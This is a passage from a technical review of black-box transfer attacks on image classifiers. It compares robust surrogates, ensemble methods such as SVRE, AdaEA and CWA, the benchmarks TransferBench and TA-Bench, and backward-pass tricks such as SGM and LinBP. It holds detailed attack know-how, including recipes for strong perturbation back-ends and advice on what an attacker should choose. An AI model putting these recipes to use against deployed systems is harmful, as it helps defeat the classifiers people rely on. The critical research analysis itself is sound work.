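| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Defended | 26.8 | 21.3 |

The two papers agree on defended victims, since defended surrogates did better against them in all three settings. The gain at 4/255 looks small partly because the error was already 28.3% without any attack. Attacks from the ordinary surrogate added 1.7 points to that, and attacks from the defended one added 4.2.

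Awad and colleagues also stress that adversarial examples transfer more often between robust models than between ordinary ones. That comparison is less reliable because it changes the victims as well as the surrogates. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and the test images were an unfiltered sample of the validation set, so the robust victims would have misclassified some of them without an attack. Comparisons within each column avoid this problem because the victims stay the same.

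Fenaux and colleagues also report that transfer doesn't consistently increase with the surrogate's robustness. They tested ten defended CIFAR-10 surrogates against other defended models, without an ordinary surrogate for comparison. Their result doesn't necessarily contradict Awad and colleagues, because defended surrogates can beat ordinary ones even if the most robust of them transfer no better than the least robust.

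The correlations between robustness and success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. With only ten surrogates, chance could easily produce these values, and a real but moderate relation could go undetected. A linear correlation can also miss a relation in which success peaks at intermediate robustness. If robustness increased in equal steps across five surrogates and their success rates were 30%, 60%, 70%, 60% and 30%, the correlation would be zero.

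Probably none of the ten surrogates was trained with the perturbation budget that transfers best to undefended victims. Springer and colleagues found that the best budget for convolutional victims was an L2 norm of 0.1, and that most of the gain in shared features had disappeared by a budget of 5. RobustBench tests its ImageNet models at 4/255 per pixel, which is an L2 norm of about 6 when every pixel uses the full budget. The poor results of defended surrogates on undefended victims are therefore expected.

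LGV's results in the same experiments support this. On CIFAR-10, LGV with the most robust surrogate caused an average error rate of 95.5% in undefended victims, close to the 98.4% from ordinary surrogates. Fenaux and colleagues think LGV's extra training removes much of the surrogate's robustness. If so, the training would bring an overly robust model back towards the peak.

The two papers conflict on undefended ImageNet victims, where a defended surrogate raised the error rate by 6 points in one paper and lowered it by 25 in the other. The attack budget probably explains part of the difference, since robust surrogates gained much more at 16/255 than at 4/255 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Awad and colleagues' models may also have been less robust than those in RobustBench, and hence closer to the peak. Fenaux and colleagues also used the surrogates from the attacks' original papers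 where they could, and the inventors of an attack tend to choose its settings on those models. Varying the attack budget and the training budget independently, with one architecture and one attack, would distinguish these explanations.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, question the usual untargeted test at 16/255 because the attack can damage an image so much that most models struggle with it, even if they share no particular weakness. They recommend untargeted tests at 4/255 or targeted tests at 16/255, using only images that every model classifies correctly before the attack. Awad and colleagues' results come from the kind of test this paper criticises. Springer and colleagues' targeted results are harder to explain by damage alone, because an attack succeeded only if the victim model predicted one chosen label.

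Wang and colleagues also find that defences of the same kind share weaknesses that plain PGD can exploit. Their clearest case is purifiers, which try to clean an image before it is classified. An attack through one purifier succeeded against others 80.4% of the time on average at 4/255. However, the surrogate and victim pipelines used the same classifier, so the attacker knew part of the victim. Wang and colleagues argue that the shared classifier doesn't guarantee transfer, since attacks through weak purifiers transferred poorly to stronger ones.

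Their finding concerns transfer within a family of defences and doesn't imply that robust surrogates work well against undefended models. They also found that transfer can be weak between a robust and an ordinary model of the same architecture, which fits Fenaux and colleagues' results. An attacker can therefore succeed more often with the same attack by choosing a surrogate with the same kind of defence as the victim. In Fenaux and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the strongest attack on defended victims added 4.6 points of error with an ordinary surrogate and 17.2 with a defended one. Evaluations that use only ordinary surrogates can thus make defended models look safer than they are.

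## Ensembles of separately trained models

An attacker who doesn't know which surrogate best matches the victim can attack several at once. Ghost Networks and LGV also attack many networks, but they derive them all from a single trained network. Separately trained models can have different architectures and share fewer quirks that arose by chance in training, so a perturbation that fools all of them is more likely to fool a model outside the group.

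### Targeted transfer with four surrogates

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that targeted examples made on one ImageNet network almost never produced the target label on another. They then treated several networks as one. If $p_k(y^*|x)$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to the target class $y^*$, their attack minimises

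$$-\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p_k(y^*|x^{adv}) + \lambda\, d(x, x^{adv})$$

The weights $w_k$ are equal and sum to 1, and $d$ measures the size of the perturbation. In practice, Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0 and controlled the size with the optimiser's learning rate.

The experiment used five networks (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 images that all five classified correctly. Each network in turn served as the victim, with the other four as surrogates. The table compares the four-surrogate ensemble with the best single surrogate for each victim.

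| Victim | Targeted success, best single surrogate | Targeted success, four surrogates | Accuracy after untargeted attack, best single surrogate | Accuracy after untargeted attack, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4 | 38 | 19 | 0 |
| ResNet-101 | 2 | 43 | 13 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 46 | 17 | 2 |
| VGG-16 | 2 | 24 | 19 | 6 |
| GoogLeNet | 1 | 11 | 5 | 5 |

Until then, targeted transfer between large networks had looked close to impossible. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the root-mean-square change per pixel was about 30 brightness levels for the targeted ensemble attack and 23 for the single-surrogate one. But larger perturbations didn't help the single surrogates, so perturbation size probably doesn't explain the improvement in targeted transfer. In the untargeted comparison, the ensemble had the smaller perturbations, about 17 levels against 23. All of these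 perturbations are large by later standards, since a budget of 16/255 caps the root-mean-square change at 16 levels.

Targeted attacks succeeded most often on the three ResNet victims, each of which had two other ResNets among its surrogates. GoogLeNet and VGG-16 had no similar model among theirs. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from using four models and how much from including a similar one.

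Liu and colleagues also submitted their targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose models, training data and label set they didn't know. They judged its labels to be close to the target for 18% of the images made on the ensemble and 2% of those made on VGG-16 alone.

A one-step attack on the ensemble was no better at producing target labels than a one-step attack on one network. One step can only move the image along a straight line, and networks predict few different labels along that line. Liu and colleagues mapped a plane containing one image and a gradient direction, and no network predicted more than 21 of the 1,000 labels on it.

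They also found that the gradients of different networks were nearly perpendicular, and suggested that the average gradient must then be nearly perpendicular to each of them. That doesn't follow for four networks. If four perpendicular gradients have equal length, their average is at 60° to each, because the cosine is $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$. The average is nearly perpendicular to some of them only if others are much longer.

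### What a second surrogate adds

In the earlier toy case, the surrogate had weights (2, −0.3, 0.5) and the victim had weights (1, 0.5, 1). The attack failed to transfer because the surrogate's second weight was negative. Suppose the attacker adds a second surrogate with weights (0.5, 1, 1) and the same margin of 0.2. The averaged weights are (1.25, 0.35, 0.75), so the signed step now darkens all three pixels by 0.1.

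| Model | Margin after the step on the first surrogate | Margin after the step on the average |
|---|---|---|
| First surrogate | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Second surrogate | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Victim | 0.05 | −0.05 |

The new step cuts the three margins by 0.22, 0.25 and 0.25, so it fools all three models. The second surrogate alone would have produced the same step, so the ensemble helps here only by protecting against a wrong choice of surrogate.

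An ensemble can also succeed where each of its members fails. Let the second surrogate have weights (−0.3, 1, 1) instead. An attacker using only this surrogate would brighten the first pixel, and the victim's margin would fall by only 0.05. The average of the two surrogates is (0.85, 0.35, 0.75), which again gives the step that fools the victim. That step lowers the second surrogate's margin by just 0.17, so the second surrogate still classifies the input correctly. An ensemble attack therefore doesn't have to fool every surrogate to fool the victim. In the targeted experiment of Liu and colleagues, between 63% and 99% of the examples produced the target label on each surrogate.

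### Averaging probabilities, logits or losses

Attackers can combine the models at three points. Liu and colleagues averaged the predicted probabilities. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, credit the other two rules, averaging logits and averaging losses, to the 2018 paper that introduced MI-FGSM. With $z_k(x)$ for the logits of model $k$, the three losses are

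$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{prob} &= -\log \sum_k w_k\, p_k(y|x) \\
\mathcal{L}_{logit} &= -\log\, \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_k w_k\, z_k(x)\Big)_y \\
\mathcal{L}_{loss} &= -\sum_k w_k \log p_k(y|x)
\end{aligned}$$

The rules differ in which models they concentrate on. One example is an untargeted attack on two models with two classes each. Model A still gives the true label a probability of 0.9, while model B gives it only 0.01. The last two columns show how strongly each rule pushes down the true label's logit in each model.

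| Average of | Combined loss | Push on A | Push on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.79 | 0.099 | 0.011 |
| Logits | 1.46 | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| Losses | 2.36 | 0.050 | 0.495 |

In an untargeted attack on two models, one of which is already fooled, averaging the models' probabilities concentrates the attack on the model that is not yet fooled. Averaging their losses concentrates it on the model that is already wrong, and averaging their logits weights both equally. In a targeted attack the pattern reverses, because the probabilities are those of the target label. Averaging probabilities then wastes most of each update on the model that already predicts that label.

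This could explain why Liu and colleagues' targeted examples produced the target label on VGG-16 at least 97% of the time but less often on other surrogates. The explanation is uncertain because they computed a separate Adam update for each of the four networks and added them together. Adam scales each update to a similar size, which should remove most of the imbalance.

Xiong and colleagues average logits in their experiments because earlier work had found this better than the alternatives. One weakness is that a network whose logits are twice as large counts twice as much in the average.

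### SVRE: trial steps on single models

Xiong and colleagues argue that the plain average overfits the ensemble because it ignores how much the models' gradients differ. Their attack, SVRE (stochastic variance reduced ensemble), adapts a technique for training models on randomly chosen examples.

1. Compute the average gradient $\bar{g}$ over all surrogates at the current image $x_t$.
2. Copy the image and take $M$ trial steps on the copy. For each step, pick one surrogate $k$ at random and use the gradient

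$$\tilde{g}_m = \nabla \mathcal{L}_k(\tilde{x}_m) - \left(\nabla \mathcal{L}_k(x_t) - \bar{g}\right)$$

3. Discard the copy and move the real image once, following the sum of the trial gradients.

The bracket in the formula is the amount by which model $k$'s gradient differed from the average at the start. If a pixel's gradient was 2 on model $k$ and 0.5 on average, and model $k$'s gradient at the trial image is 1.6, SVRE uses 1.6 − (2 − 0.5) = 0.1. This is the starting average plus the change in model $k$'s gradient since the start.

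The experiments used a budget of 16/255 and ten iterations. Attacks on each of four undefended networks used the other three as surrogates. Attacks on adversarially trained networks used all four as surrogates. The table gives average success rates.

| Back-end | Undefended, plain average | Undefended, SVRE | Adversarially trained, plain average | Adversarially trained, SVRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
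| I-FGSM | 62.8 | 79.0 | 22.4 | 34.1 |
| MI-FGSM | 84.1 | 93.6 | 44.0 | 54.2 |
| TIM | 86.0 | 91.3 | 67.1 | 84.4 |
| TIM and DIM | 93.3 | 96.1 | 83.1 | 93.0 |
| TIM, DIM and SIM | 97.1 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 97.4 |

The gain shrinks from 16 points to 1 on undefended victims as the back-end improves, partly because little room remains above 97%. SVRE also needs nine times as many gradients as plain averaging. To check whether the extra computation alone could explain the gain, Xiong and colleagues ran plain averaging with MI-FGSM for more iterations. Its success fell as they added iterations, up to the 360 gradients that SVRE uses.

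But extra iterations are a poor use of those gradients. Adding SIM to plain averaging takes five times as much computation, and plain averaging with SIM, TIM and DIM beats SVRE with only TIM and DIM on both groups of victim models. An attacker with a fixed amount of computation would do better to add SIM than SVRE.

Variance reduction, which SVRE is named for, is a doubtful explanation of why it works. The original technique reduces the noise that comes from using one random example in place of the full set. Plain averaging already uses every surrogate at every step, so it has no such noise to reduce. SVRE adds the look-ahead. With four surrogates, it takes 16 trial steps of 1.6 brightness levels, enough to reach the edge of the budget, then uses gradients from that whole path for the real step.

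### AdaEA: weights from a test on the other surrogates

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, keep the average but change the weights at each step. Their attack, AdaEA, makes a trial image from each surrogate's gradient and measures the loss it causes on the others. If $s_{k,i}$ is the loss on model $k$ of the image made with model $i$'s gradient, model $i$ gets the score

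$$\rho_i = \frac{\beta}{K-1} \sum_{k \neq i} \frac{s_{k,i}}{s_{k,k}}$$

A softmax turns the scores into weights. For two surrogates with average ratios of 0.5 and 0.3, the paper's $\beta = 10$ gives scores of 5 and 3, and weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Modest differences in transfer between the surrogates can therefore lead the attack to rely mostly on one of them.

AdaEA also filters the gradient by comparing the surrogates' gradients across the three colour channels at each pixel. If their average cosine similarity is −0.3 or lower, it leaves the pixel unchanged in that step. The scoring takes about $K^2$ extra forward passes per step but no extra gradients, so AdaEA needs much less computation than SVRE.

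Chen and colleagues used two convolutional networks and two transformers as surrogates and tested the attacks on eight victim models, which also included both types. They ran I-FGSM for 20 iterations with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Dataset | Plain average | SVRE | AdaEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26.6 | 29.4 | 45.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.8 | 66.2 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet | 46.4 | 46.4 | 49.4 |

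AdaEA's large gain is specific to CIFAR-10. In a separate test on that dataset, the filter alone raised average success from 27.3% to 42.4%, and the adaptive weights alone raised it to 39.8%. Using both raised it to 44.8%, only 2.4 points more than the filter alone.

SVRE does badly in these experiments. On CIFAR-10 it reached 23.0% with MI-FGSM, against 37.1% for the plain average, and 33.5% with DIM, against 72.4%. Xiong and colleagues had found gains with both back-ends. One difference is that Chen and colleagues took four trial steps per iteration, which they called SVRE's default, but the default is four per surrogate. Fewer trial steps should reduce SVRE's gain but should not cause a 39-point loss, so something else in the implementation or the setting probably differed too.

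The choice of surrogates can matter more than their number or how the attack weights them. Chen and colleagues varied the ensemble while keeping the CIFAR-10 victims fixed. The last four columns give average success rates. BiT-50 is a convolutional network.

| Surrogates | Convolutional victims, plain average | Convolutional victims, AdaEA | Transformer victims, plain average | Transformer victims, AdaEA |
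|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, BiT-50 | 50.9 | 56.8 | 10.8 | 13.6 |
| ViT-T, DeiT-T, Swin-T | 36.7 | 36.5 | 69.8 | 72.7 |
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, ViT-T, DeiT-T | 31.6 | 42.9 | 24.4 | 51.0 |

Under plain averaging, the ensemble of three transformers beats the mixed ensemble of four models on both transformer and convolutional victims. Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer more easily from transformers to convolutional networks than the reverse. The transformer ensemble's success rate on transformer victims is very high because each of the three victims was a larger version of one of the surrogates. AdaEA helps most in the mixed ensemble, where the gradients differ most, but even with AdaEA, that ensemble does much worse on transformer victims than the transformer ensemble does with plain averaging.

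### CWA and SMER

The common weakness attack (CWA) aims for a point that is close to an optimum of every surrogate at once. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, give its objective for a targeted attack, which minimises

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\mathcal{L}(f_k(p_k), y^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x - p_k)^\top H_k (x - p_k)\right]$$

Here $p_k$ is the optimum of model $k$ nearest to the current image $x$, and $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives at that point. The second term is the extra loss from model $k$ because $x$ isn't at its optimum. In one dimension, with curvature $h$ and distance $u$, this term is $\frac{1}{2}hu^2$. Halving the distance between the optima therefore reduces it as much as cutting the curvature to a quarter.

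CWA pursues both by favouring flat regions and encouraging the surrogates' gradients to align. Its premise is that the victim has an optimum near those of the surrogates. An image close to the surrogates' optima should then be close to the victim's too, and in a flat region the remaining distance has little effect on the loss.

SMER learns its ensemble weights during the attack, whereas AdaEA computes its weights from a fixed formula. The 2026 benchmark compares all four methods with plain averaging.

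### How success grows with the number of surrogates

Most ensemble attacks use three or four surrogates. Liu, Chen and colleagues' scaling study used up to 64, drawn at random from a pool of public classifiers that ranged from AlexNet to recent transformers. The attack combined CWA with random changes to the image's frequency spectrum and ran for 40 iterations at 8/255. It tried to make seven victims, all Swin, ConvNeXt or ResNeXt models, predict one of five target labels on 100 images. The success rate followed

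$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log K + C$$

where $\alpha$ depends on the victim's architecture and the target label, and $C$ also on the attack's settings. Under this formula, going from one surrogate to two adds as much as going from 32 to 64. The paper describes success as "converging exponentially", but the formula implies that each equal gain takes exponentially more models. The growth must also stop eventually because no rate can exceed 100%. In untargeted tests, Liu and colleagues had to lower the budget to 2/255 to keep the curve from reaching that ceiling.

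Larger ensembles also helped against defended victim models, even though the surrogates were ordinary models. Success rose by more than 20 points against adversarially trained models, more than 30 against DiffPure (which purifies the image with a generative model), and more than 70 against an older denoising defence.

A simple calculation gives growth of roughly this kind. Suppose all gradients have equal length, and any two models, including the victim, have gradients with a cosine similarity of $c$. The average over $K$ surrogates then has this cosine with the victim's gradient:

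$$\frac{c\sqrt{K}}{\sqrt{1+(K-1)c}}$$

With $c = 0.05$, the cosine is 0.05 for one surrogate, 0.09 for four, 0.15 for 16 and 0.20 for 64. Each fourfold increase in the number of surrogates adds about 0.05, so the growth is roughly logarithmic over this range, but the cosine can never exceed $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$. Averaging removes what is peculiar to each surrogate, but the victim also differs from what the models share, and the size of that difference sets the limit.

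The paper's theorem gives a different relationship, in which the attack's average loss over a distribution of models approaches the best achievable value at a rate of $1/K$ if the surrogates are drawn independently from that distribution. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their experiments don't meet this condition, since they share training data, and that the theorem doesn't directly explain the measured curve. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply similar tools from statistical learning theory to ensemble attacks.

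The logarithmic law also depends on the optimiser. Only SVRE and CWA followed it, while with MI-FGSM success rose more slowly as the ensemble grew. Liu and colleagues attribute this to conflict between the gradients, which shrinks their average towards zero. Some shrinkage is unavoidable, since in the calculation above the average of 64 gradients is only a quarter as long as each one. A short average shouldn't by itself stop MI-FGSM, which rescales every gradient and then keeps only the signs. More likely, the average at many pixels is so close to zero that its sign changes from step to step.

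When the $K$ models in an ensemble are drawn at random from a pool of 64, each model is included with probability $K/64$, so a larger ensemble is also more likely to include the surrogate most like the victim. The pool contained ResNets, which are closely related to the ResNeXt victims, and several transformers. Part of the measured growth could therefore come from similarity rather than averaging. Growing the ensemble from models that are all equally unlike the victim would separate the two effects.

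### TransferBench: similar surrogates and wasted queries

*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tests the role of similarity directly, mainly for ensemble attacks that also query the victim. These attacks make a candidate image on the surrogates, submit it to the victim, and use the response to refine the next candidate, for example by changing the ensemble weights. Their inventors claim high success after only a few queries. *TransferBench* argues that these claims come from favourable tests, with well-matched surrogates, undefended victims and no comparison with attacks that skip the refinement.

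The eight published methods it examines had used ensembles of very different sizes. SubSpace, Hybrid and DSA used three surrogates, SimbaODS, GFCS and GAA four, DSWEA ten and BASES 20. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), which introduced BASES, found that size alone makes a difference. Its targeted attacks succeeded more often as the ensemble grew from four surrogates to ten and then 20, and with ten they fooled a DenseNet-121 victim 98% of the time. A method with 20 surrogates can therefore beat one with three even if its algorithm is no better.

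The benchmark covers 15 attacks and 11 victim models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It has 16 scenarios according to its website and 17 according to its abstract, and they fall into three main kinds.

| Scenario | Surrogates | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | From architectures similar to the victim's | Undefended |
| Heterogeneous | From other architecture families | Undefended |
| Robust and homogeneous | From similar architectures | Trained to resist attacks |

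Every attack has the same query budget, and the benchmark records the success rate and the average number of queries per success. The baselines, which include a plain average of the surrogates, do not use the victim's responses to refine the image.

Attacks transferred well from surrogates similar to the victim but far worse from ensembles of other model families. Brau and colleagues conclude that most of the gains reported in earlier papers came from similarity between surrogate and victim, not from the design of the algorithm. This agrees with the 2016 results on ResNet victims and with AdaEA's results for transformer ensembles. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's architecture should therefore expect rates much lower than those published.

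According to Brau and colleagues' conference slides, the published methods did worse than the baselines in every scenario, and attacking robust victims remained an open problem. The slides and accompanying poster don't give success rates for these results, so they don't show how far behind the methods were.

In *TransferBench*, refining the attack with the victim's responses never beat the plain average. Keeping the weights fixed and using queries only to check whether a candidate had succeeded worked better. Contrary to the original papers, *TransferBench* concludes that refinement helps little or not at all.

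One reason may be that a query attack gets several attempts at each image. If each candidate had an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts would succeed 83% of the time without any refinement. Real attempts on the same image are less independent, but some of the success that earlier papers credited to refinement could have come from repeated attempts. Changing the ensemble weights is also a narrow search. Four surrogates leave only three proportions to adjust, and there may be no mixture of their gradients that gives a direction that fools the victim model.

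Despite this result, queries can still help. When Suya and colleagues combined plain transfer with Square Attack, the victim model's responses clearly helped, but the attack needed many more queries than the few these ensemble methods are supposed to need.

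## The 2023 TA-Bench experiment: the same attacks on a stronger optimiser

Most of the gains reported so far were measured on I-FGSM or MI-FGSM, and some may disappear on a stronger back-end. Li and colleagues built TA-Bench, their 2023 benchmark of more than 30 transfer attacks, partly to check this. They ran the feature-level and parameter-level attacks on both plain I-FGSM and a much stronger back-end.

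### Ten surrogates and their victims

TA-Bench uses ten ImageNet classifiers. Five are convolutional (ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception-v3, EfficientNetV2-M and ConvNeXt-B), four are vision transformers (ViT-B, DeiT-B, BEiT-B and Swin-B), and one, MLP-Mixer-B, uses neither convolution nor attention. Each model serves in turn as the surrogate, with the other nine as victims. The test set is 5,000 images that all ten models classify correctly. Every attack has a budget of 8/255 and runs for 100 steps of 1/255, and the victims keep their normal resizing and cropping.

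Li and colleagues average remaining accuracy over the nine victims. For methods that run on every surrogate, they also average over the ten surrogates. Lower remaining accuracy means a stronger attack.

The TA-Bench team tuned each method's main settings, such as the choice of layer, on 500 separate images. But they used the same ten models for tuning and testing, so the settings may suit those models in particular. To check this, they attacked 15 further models, seven convolutional and eight transformers, with the same settings. Members of the team had also invented ILA++, LinBP and the Bayesian method, which is a possible source of bias in favour of those methods.

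### How the strong back-end was built

Li and colleagues searched over combinations of optimisers and input augmentations, testing each combination on all ten surrogates. The best one has five parts.

- Uniform noise, drawn afresh at each step and as large as the perturbation budget, added to the image.
- Patch dropping, which cuts the perturbation into patches and removes a random half of them.
- DIM's random resizing and padding.
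- TIM's shifts, of up to three pixels. Li and colleagues shifted the image itself, because this transferred better than smoothing the gradient.
- PI-FGSM, a form of momentum. As *BlackboxBench* (2023) describes it, the attack looks ahead along the previous step's gradient before computing the next one.

Each step applies the random changes to a single copy of the image, so the combination needs one gradient per step, as I-FGSM does. The next table gives remaining accuracy for some of the combinations.

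| Back-end | All ten surrogates | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 91.84 | 88.36 | 93.72 | 90.83 |
| I-FGSM | 91.58 | 87.79 | 93.71 | 90.28 |
| I-FGSM with uniform noise | 89.32 | 85.01 | 93.03 | 89.12 |
| I-FGSM with SIM | 88.26 | 86.21 | 91.74 | 88.79 |
| PI-FGSM | 87.64 | 82.46 | 90.24 | 87.06 |
| All five parts | 42.42 | 35.70 | 58.62 | 32.74 |
| All five parts with SIM | 43.28 | 42.92 | 60.55 | 36.74 |

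The average success rate, 100% minus these figures, rises from 8% for PGD and I-FGSM to 58% for the strong back-end, with the same number of gradients. PGD's random start makes almost no difference, lowering the success rate by a quarter of a point on the plain attack and by about as much with all five parts in place. The kind of momentum hardly matters either, since replacing PI-FGSM with MI-FGSM gives an average accuracy of 42.46%.

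Adding more augmentation, in the form of SIM's darkened copies, weakens the strong back-end on average. Li and colleagues suggest that the image then looks too unlike a natural one. The effect depends heavily on the surrogate, though. SIM raises remaining accuracy by 7 points with ResNet-50, which means a weaker attack, but lowers it by 9 points with EfficientNetV2-M.

The strong back-end also beats attacks that train an image generator to produce the perturbations. With ResNet-152 as the substitute model, it reduced the victim models' accuracy to 31.14%, compared with 52.91% for the best of seven generator-based attacks.

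### Variance tuning, IR and TAIG at equal numbers of gradients

Three of the methods in TA-Bench compute many gradients per step, so Li and colleagues tested them separately. They compared each with its own baseline, which averaged the same number of ordinary gradients over simple random changes to the input.

| Method | What it adds to the attack | Random changes in the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance tuning (VT) | A correction from gradients near the previous image | Uniform noise |
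| IR | A penalty on interaction between parts of the perturbation | Patch dropping |
| TAIG | Integrated gradients, computed along a dark-to-bright path like NAA's | Scaling and uniform noise |

All three baselines reduced the victim models' average accuracy more than the methods they imitate did. This was also true when Li and colleagues limited the perturbation's length instead of the change to each pixel. They conclude that these methods may work because of augmentation and averaging, not the mechanisms their inventors proposed.

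For variance tuning, the formula suggests why. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021) corrects the current gradient with gradients from around the previous image. If $\nabla_t$ is the gradient at step $t$ and $\bar\nabla_{t-1}$ is the average over random points near the previous image, the corrected gradient is

$$\nabla_t + (\bar\nabla_{t-1} - \nabla_{t-1}) = \bar\nabla_{t-1} + (\nabla_t - \nabla_{t-1})$$

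The right-hand side is the average gradient over noisy images, one step out of date, plus the difference between two single gradients. The averaging does not reduce the noise in that difference. Suppose that, for one pixel, the average is 0.5 and the single gradients at the last two steps are 2 and then −1. Variance tuning gives 0.5 + (−1 − 2) = −2.5, which moves the pixel in the opposite direction from the average. The baseline uses only the average, computed at the current image.

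The result for IR is less damaging to the idea behind it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) argues that perturbations transfer worse when their parts interact. If two patches each raise the loss by 1 alone but raise it by 5 together, their interaction is 3. IR penalises interaction directly, but patch dropping also discourages it. When a random half of the patches is dropped at each step, any two both remain only about a quarter of the time, and a perturbation that needs both fails in the other steps. The test therefore shows that an attacker doesn't need the explicit penalty, but it leaves open whether interaction harms transfer.

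### Feature-level attacks on the two back-ends

The next table gives remaining accuracy averaged over the ten surrogates. The last two columns also use the strong back-end, one with the 15 extra victims and the other with a budget of 16/255.

| Attack | I-FGSM | Strong back-end | 15 other victims | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-end alone | 91.58 | 42.42 | 52.65 | 22.73 |
| TAP | 91.25 | 51.54 | 62.13 | 25.85 |
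| FIA | 80.07 | 54.14 | 62.92 | 36.55 |
| ILA++ | 79.85 | 41.50 | 52.96 | 18.54 |
| NAA | 72.65 | 42.60 | 53.48 | 22.93 |

FIA, ILA++ and NAA all look worthwhile when run on I-FGSM, where NAA beats the baseline by 19 points. On the strong back-end, NAA no longer beats the baseline, and FIA does 12 points worse than using no feature loss at all. Of the older distance-based attacks, NRDM only equalled the baseline on I-FGSM and FDA did worse, so neither had a lead to lose on the stronger back-end.

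ILA++ is the only feature-level attack in the table that improves on the strong back-end. The gain is only 0.9 points, and it disappears on the 15 other victims. With a limit on the perturbation's length, ILA++ is 5 points worse than the back-end alone. But with a budget of 16/255, it is 4 points better, and ILA without the regression is 5 points better, at 17.69%. ILA may therefore still help an attacker with a large budget.

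ILA may hold up better than FIA because a better optimiser can give it a better guide, while the weights in FIA and NAA don't depend on the optimiser.

FIA's losses also occur mainly on newer surrogates. Averaged over ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception-v3, the kinds of network used in the original FIA tests, FIA leaves 49.7% accuracy and the back-end alone leaves 47.6%. With EfficientNetV2-M as the surrogate, the figures are 76.9% and 53.0%. Adding FIA therefore makes little difference on the older networks and weakens the attack on many of the newer ones.

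This result bears on whether FIA's gain comes from identifying important features or from the averaging its masks provide. The FIA paper measured a gain even over attacks that used augmentation. TA-Bench uses stronger augmentation, half the perturbation budget and ten times as many steps as that paper did, and the gain disappears even on the older networks. This favours the averaging explanation, but FIA may instead only converge faster, in which case the extra steps could have let the ordinary attack catch up.

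The layers that Li and colleagues selected are further evidence. With I-FGSM, the best layer was early or middle for most surrogates, in line with the papers that introduced these attacks. With the strong back-end, the best layer moved deeper in all ten surrogates for FIA and NAA, and in nine for ILA. In ViT-B, which has 12 blocks, FIA's best layer moved from the second block to the last.

Using a loss on the last block is close to an ordinary attack on the output, because only the classification layer comes after that block. The advantage of middle layers in the earlier tests therefore seems to depend on a weak back-end. Augmentation may remove much of the surrogate-specific detail that makes late layers a poor choice under I-FGSM.

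### SGM and LinBP: changing the backward pass

Some methods keep the classification loss and the forward pass, and change only how the gradient travels back through the surrogate. The skip gradient method (SGM) of Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, does this in residual networks. For a block with input $z$ and residual module $f$, the ordinary backward pass multiplies the gradient by the left-hand factor below. SGM uses the right-hand one, with a decay factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

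$$1 + \frac{\partial f}{\partial z} \qquad\qquad 1 + \gamma \frac{\partial f}{\partial z}$$

The factors multiply across blocks. With three blocks and $\gamma = 0.5$, the part of the gradient that passes through all three residual modules is scaled by $1/8$, while the part that passes only through skip connections keeps its full weight. This scaling needs no extra computation.

Wu and colleagues got the idea for SGM from a test on ResNet-18, in which sending the gradient around the last two residual modules raised success against VGG-19 from 52.5% to 62.1%. With a budget of 16/255 and ten steps, SGM raised PGD's success against Inception-v3 from 22.8% to 36.7% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and from 36.0% to 65.5% with DenseNet-201, which has many more skip connections. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) extends the method to transformers and Inception-type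 networks.

*Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2020) introduced linear backpropagation (LinBP). Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A unit with an input of −0.1 has a gradient of zero, even though a small change to the image could make that input positive. LinBP runs the network forwards as usual, but computes the gradient as if the ReLUs in the later layers weren't there. In residual blocks it also rescales the gradient so that the residual module doesn't outweigh the skip connection.

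Guo and colleagues built on Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity argument by removing the ReLUs from the last two blocks of a VGG-19 without retraining it. This raised I-FGSM's success against another CIFAR-10 network from 64% to 77%. LinBP, which leaves the forward pass intact, raised it to 92%. But *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability* (2023) reports slightly better transfer from ResNet-50 to all nine victim models when the ReLU's derivative is replaced with a less linear substitute than LinBP's.

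The choice of victims strongly affects how LinBP ranks. Guo and colleagues used five convolutional victims and 300 steps, whereas more than half of the nine victims in TA-Bench are not convolutional. The next table gives success rates on I-FGSM from ResNet-50, at nearly equal budgets.

| Attack | Guo and colleagues, 0.03 | TA-Bench, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 22.2 | 12.2 |
| SGM | 32.0 | 27.4 |
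| ILA | 41.0 | 25.2 |
| LinBP | 46.2 | 24.2 |

SGM moves from third to first, swapping places with LinBP. The gap between the two methods widens on the strong back-end. The table below gives remaining accuracy on the 15 victim models not used for tuning.

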